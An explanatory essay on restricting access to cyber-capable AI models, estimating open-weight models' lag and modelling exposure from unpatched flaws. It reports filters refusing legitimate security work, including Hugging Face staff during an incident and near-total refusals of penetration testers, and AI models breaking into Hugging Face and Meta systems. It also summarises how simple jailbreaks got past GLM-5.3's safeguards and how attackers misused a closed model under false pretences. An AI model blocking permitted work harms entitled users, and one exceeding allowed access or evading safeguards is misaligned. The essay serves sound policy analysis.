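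In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a less restricted product, its business customers used it with Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By about the same date, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code, while volunteers have to coordinate with whoever reported the flaw. The flaws may also have differed in severity. Still, it seems that who does the repairs can matter more than whether they have the best model.

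### How long does the head start last?

A head start ends when attackers can get a similar model without going through the developer, most likely by downloading one. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot AI was due to release its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main tests.

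ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs websites' code in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards taking control. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. But Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, running code of its own choosing, which the best closed models reached on about half of the flaws.

The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The testers gave each model a way into the network and up to 100 million tokens per attempt to carry out an attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got about halfway through the attack on average, well short of the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven.

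The network was easier than a real one because nobody was defending it, alarms had no consequences and its builders had deliberately left a route through. The institutes also based Kimi K3's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone, so that score is quite uncertain.

The American models were tested with their outer safeguards turned off, which is the right way to compare ability, but most attackers can't get those versions. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. Someone who can't pass a developer's checks has to choose between a weaker model that will attempt an attack and a stronger one that usually refuses, so Kimi K3 may be more useful to them than one would expect from its scores.

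TechInformed reported that Moonshot later released the weights. Within weeks, another Chinese company, Z.ai, had a stronger model, GLM-5.3. On 14 August, Z.ai announced that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks and give selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This was in effect a very short version of Glasswing. Anthropic and OpenAI have kept their restrictions in place for much longer, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

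In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the models Glasswing had been preparing for "have now arrived". If so, the head start lasted less than five months, from early April to late August. In June, Anthropic expected many companies to have such models in 6 to 12 months, but one company was close within three.

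But GLM-5.3 may not fully match Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai's own ExploitBench figures were 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. In six hours of a separate test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Anthropic also has an interest in presenting a rival's unrestricted model as dangerous, so its claim that the head start is over deserves some caution.

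### Why estimates of the gap differ

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the cyber abilities of GLM-5.3 with those of the best closed models, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) finds a much shorter gap in overall ability for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a later model from Moonshot. Epoch AI, CAISI (2026) and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* made their own estimates earlier in the year.

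| Source | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Overall ability of the best open-weight models | 4 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2, short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2, simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 months |
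| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall | 93 days |

Part of the difference comes from the tasks. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier on short puzzles than on long attacks, where a model has to follow a plan for hours. AISI couldn't tell whether the model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of the plan.

According to Maier (2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. Attackers therefore wouldn't choose the best overall open-weight model, and Raschka's three-month figure shouldn't be read as an estimate for cyber capabilities.

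Raschka's figure also depends on when it is measured. The gap was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. He counts only closed models that the public can use, which excludes Mythos Preview, available to partners from April. That makes sense for comparing products, but it understates the private head start.

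Some models do better on tests that their developers could study in advance. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

The cyber estimates are the relevant ones for Glasswing. If GLM-5.3 was six or seven months behind the frontier at its release, it matched the frontier of roughly February, before Anthropic gave partners Mythos Preview. By that measure, the partners still had a lead at the end of August. AISI describes such a gap as "preparation time" for defenders, and had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Six months seems a reasonable assumption for planning, though one unusually good release could shorten the gap.

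### When does a head start help?

Whether six months is enough depends on how fast people repair what they find. Suppose defenders use a new model to find 3,000 serious flaws, and attackers get a similar model six months later. If defenders fix *r* flaws a month, the number still open at that point is

3,000 − 6*r*

A simple measure of the danger is the flaw-month, which is one flaw left open for one month while attackers have a model that could find it. Suppose also that once the model is on general sale, more defenders join and together fix 250 flaws a month. These numbers are assumptions, except that 100 fixes a month is close to the open-source record.

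| Scenario | Repairs per month in the first six months | Open flaws when attackers get the ability | Flaw-months of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release at once | 250 | 3,000 | 18,000 |
| Restriction, with slow repairs | 100 | 2,400 | 11,520 |
| Restriction, with fast repairs | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Restriction, with no repairs | 0 | 3,000 | 18,000 |
| Restriction, but attackers already have a similar model | 100 | 3,000 | 27,720 |

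If repairs are slow, 2,400 flaws remain after six months. Defenders need another 9.6 months to fix them at 250 a month. An average of 1,200 flaws are open during that time, so exposure is 1,200 × 9.6 = 11,520 flaw-months. The restriction reduces exposure by 36%, even though most of the flaws are still open when it ends.

If nobody uses the six months to fix flaws, the restriction only delays the same exposure. This is a realistic danger for software that no partner maintains. If attackers already have a similar model, the restriction increases exposure by about half, because defenders who would have fixed more flaws can't use the tool.

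That last result depends on more users making more repairs. If maintainers' time is the limit, a general release might also produce only 100 repairs a month. Restriction would then do no harm when attackers already have a similar model, and would still reduce exposure by 36% when they don't. The complaints from open-source maintainers suggest that time is often the limit for volunteers, but a company with its own programmers could probably fix more if it had the model.

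The example leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding. It also treats a flaw as closed once somebody writes a patch, but users still have to install it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could use fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to attack six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A published fix can show an attacker where the flaw is, so if developers repair flaws faster, updates also need to be shipped and installed faster.

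### How well do the barriers hold?

Attackers who can get past a developer's safeguards don't have to wait for an open-weight model to get the capability. This fear was behind the June directive. Anthropic then added a classifier to Fable 5 that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

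The 99% figure comes from Anthropic and covers only one technique, so it doesn't show how many others might work. Anthropic added that the answers that still get through wouldn't be detailed enough to help an attacker, and that CAISI's testers had called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". It also began inviting outside researchers to report further weaknesses in Fable 5, which is sensible because no developer can test for every method itself.

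Hosted models seem much harder to misuse than open ones. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The tests are less informative about skilled attackers, who wouldn't stop at simple techniques. Z.ai had planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users, but it can't check the identity of someone who runs a downloaded copy.

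Identity checks are harder to evaluate, because a developer can count only the impostors it catches. In the documented espionage campaign of 2025, attackers used a closed model under false pretences, though this was before Anthropic made its checks stricter.

These barriers don't apply to a developer's own experiments, such as the test in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a BBC report that Meta disclosed a similar intrusion by its own AI in August. They argue that governments pay too much attention to the terms on which companies release models and too little to how people run them.

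### The legitimate work that filters block

Developers publish few figures on how often their filters stop honest users. Anthropic reports that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions fell back to a weaker model, but the rate could be much higher for some groups. If 2% of sessions belonged to security staff and half of those fell back, they would add only one percentage point to the total, yet the people who most need the model would find it unreliable.

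Anthropic tightened the filters at the end of June but did not say how much the rate of false alarms rose. It later expected about 60% fewer interruptions in its coding tool with Fable 5.1. This suggests that it considered more than half of the earlier interruptions unnecessary, unless it had also decided to accept more risk.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol complied with only 1.5% of requests for advanced offensive security work, so a penetration tester with a signed contract could expect a refusal almost every time on the standard tier, as OpenAI intended.

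The harm a refusal does also depends on when it happens. A developer who has to rephrase a question about a bug loses a minute or two, but Hugging Face's staff had requests refused while they were investigating a break-in.

### Time, favouritism and wider access

Firefox is the best example for people who think restricting access gives developers useful time to fix flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws months before anyone could download a model like GLM-5.3, and Firefox's roughly 200 million users benefited without needing access to Mythos Preview. The argument is much weaker for the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned, where 88% of reports had no known patch by November.

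Mozilla passed most of the benefit of its access on to Firefox users by fixing the browser, which also partly answers the complaint that restriction mostly favours the few who are chosen. The complaint is fairer when applied to partners whose work mainly protects themselves, and to countries whose access depends on a foreign government.

Others want to give the tools to far more people. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face makes the strongest version of this case, arguing for open weights rather than just verified access. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he argues that the systems that stopped one attack could fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies that this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

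Papadatos's objection is a good argument against open weights, because anyone can download them, including the gang. It is a weaker argument against verified access, which lets a developer admit the hospital's software supplier and keep monitoring for misuse. The results from Claude Security suggest that wider access works well for companies that can fix their own code.

Wider access would do less for volunteer maintainers, who already have more reports than they can handle. Keeping the model restricted wouldn't help them much either, because at the current rate, another six months would yield about 600 more patches against a backlog of nearly 4,500 reports.
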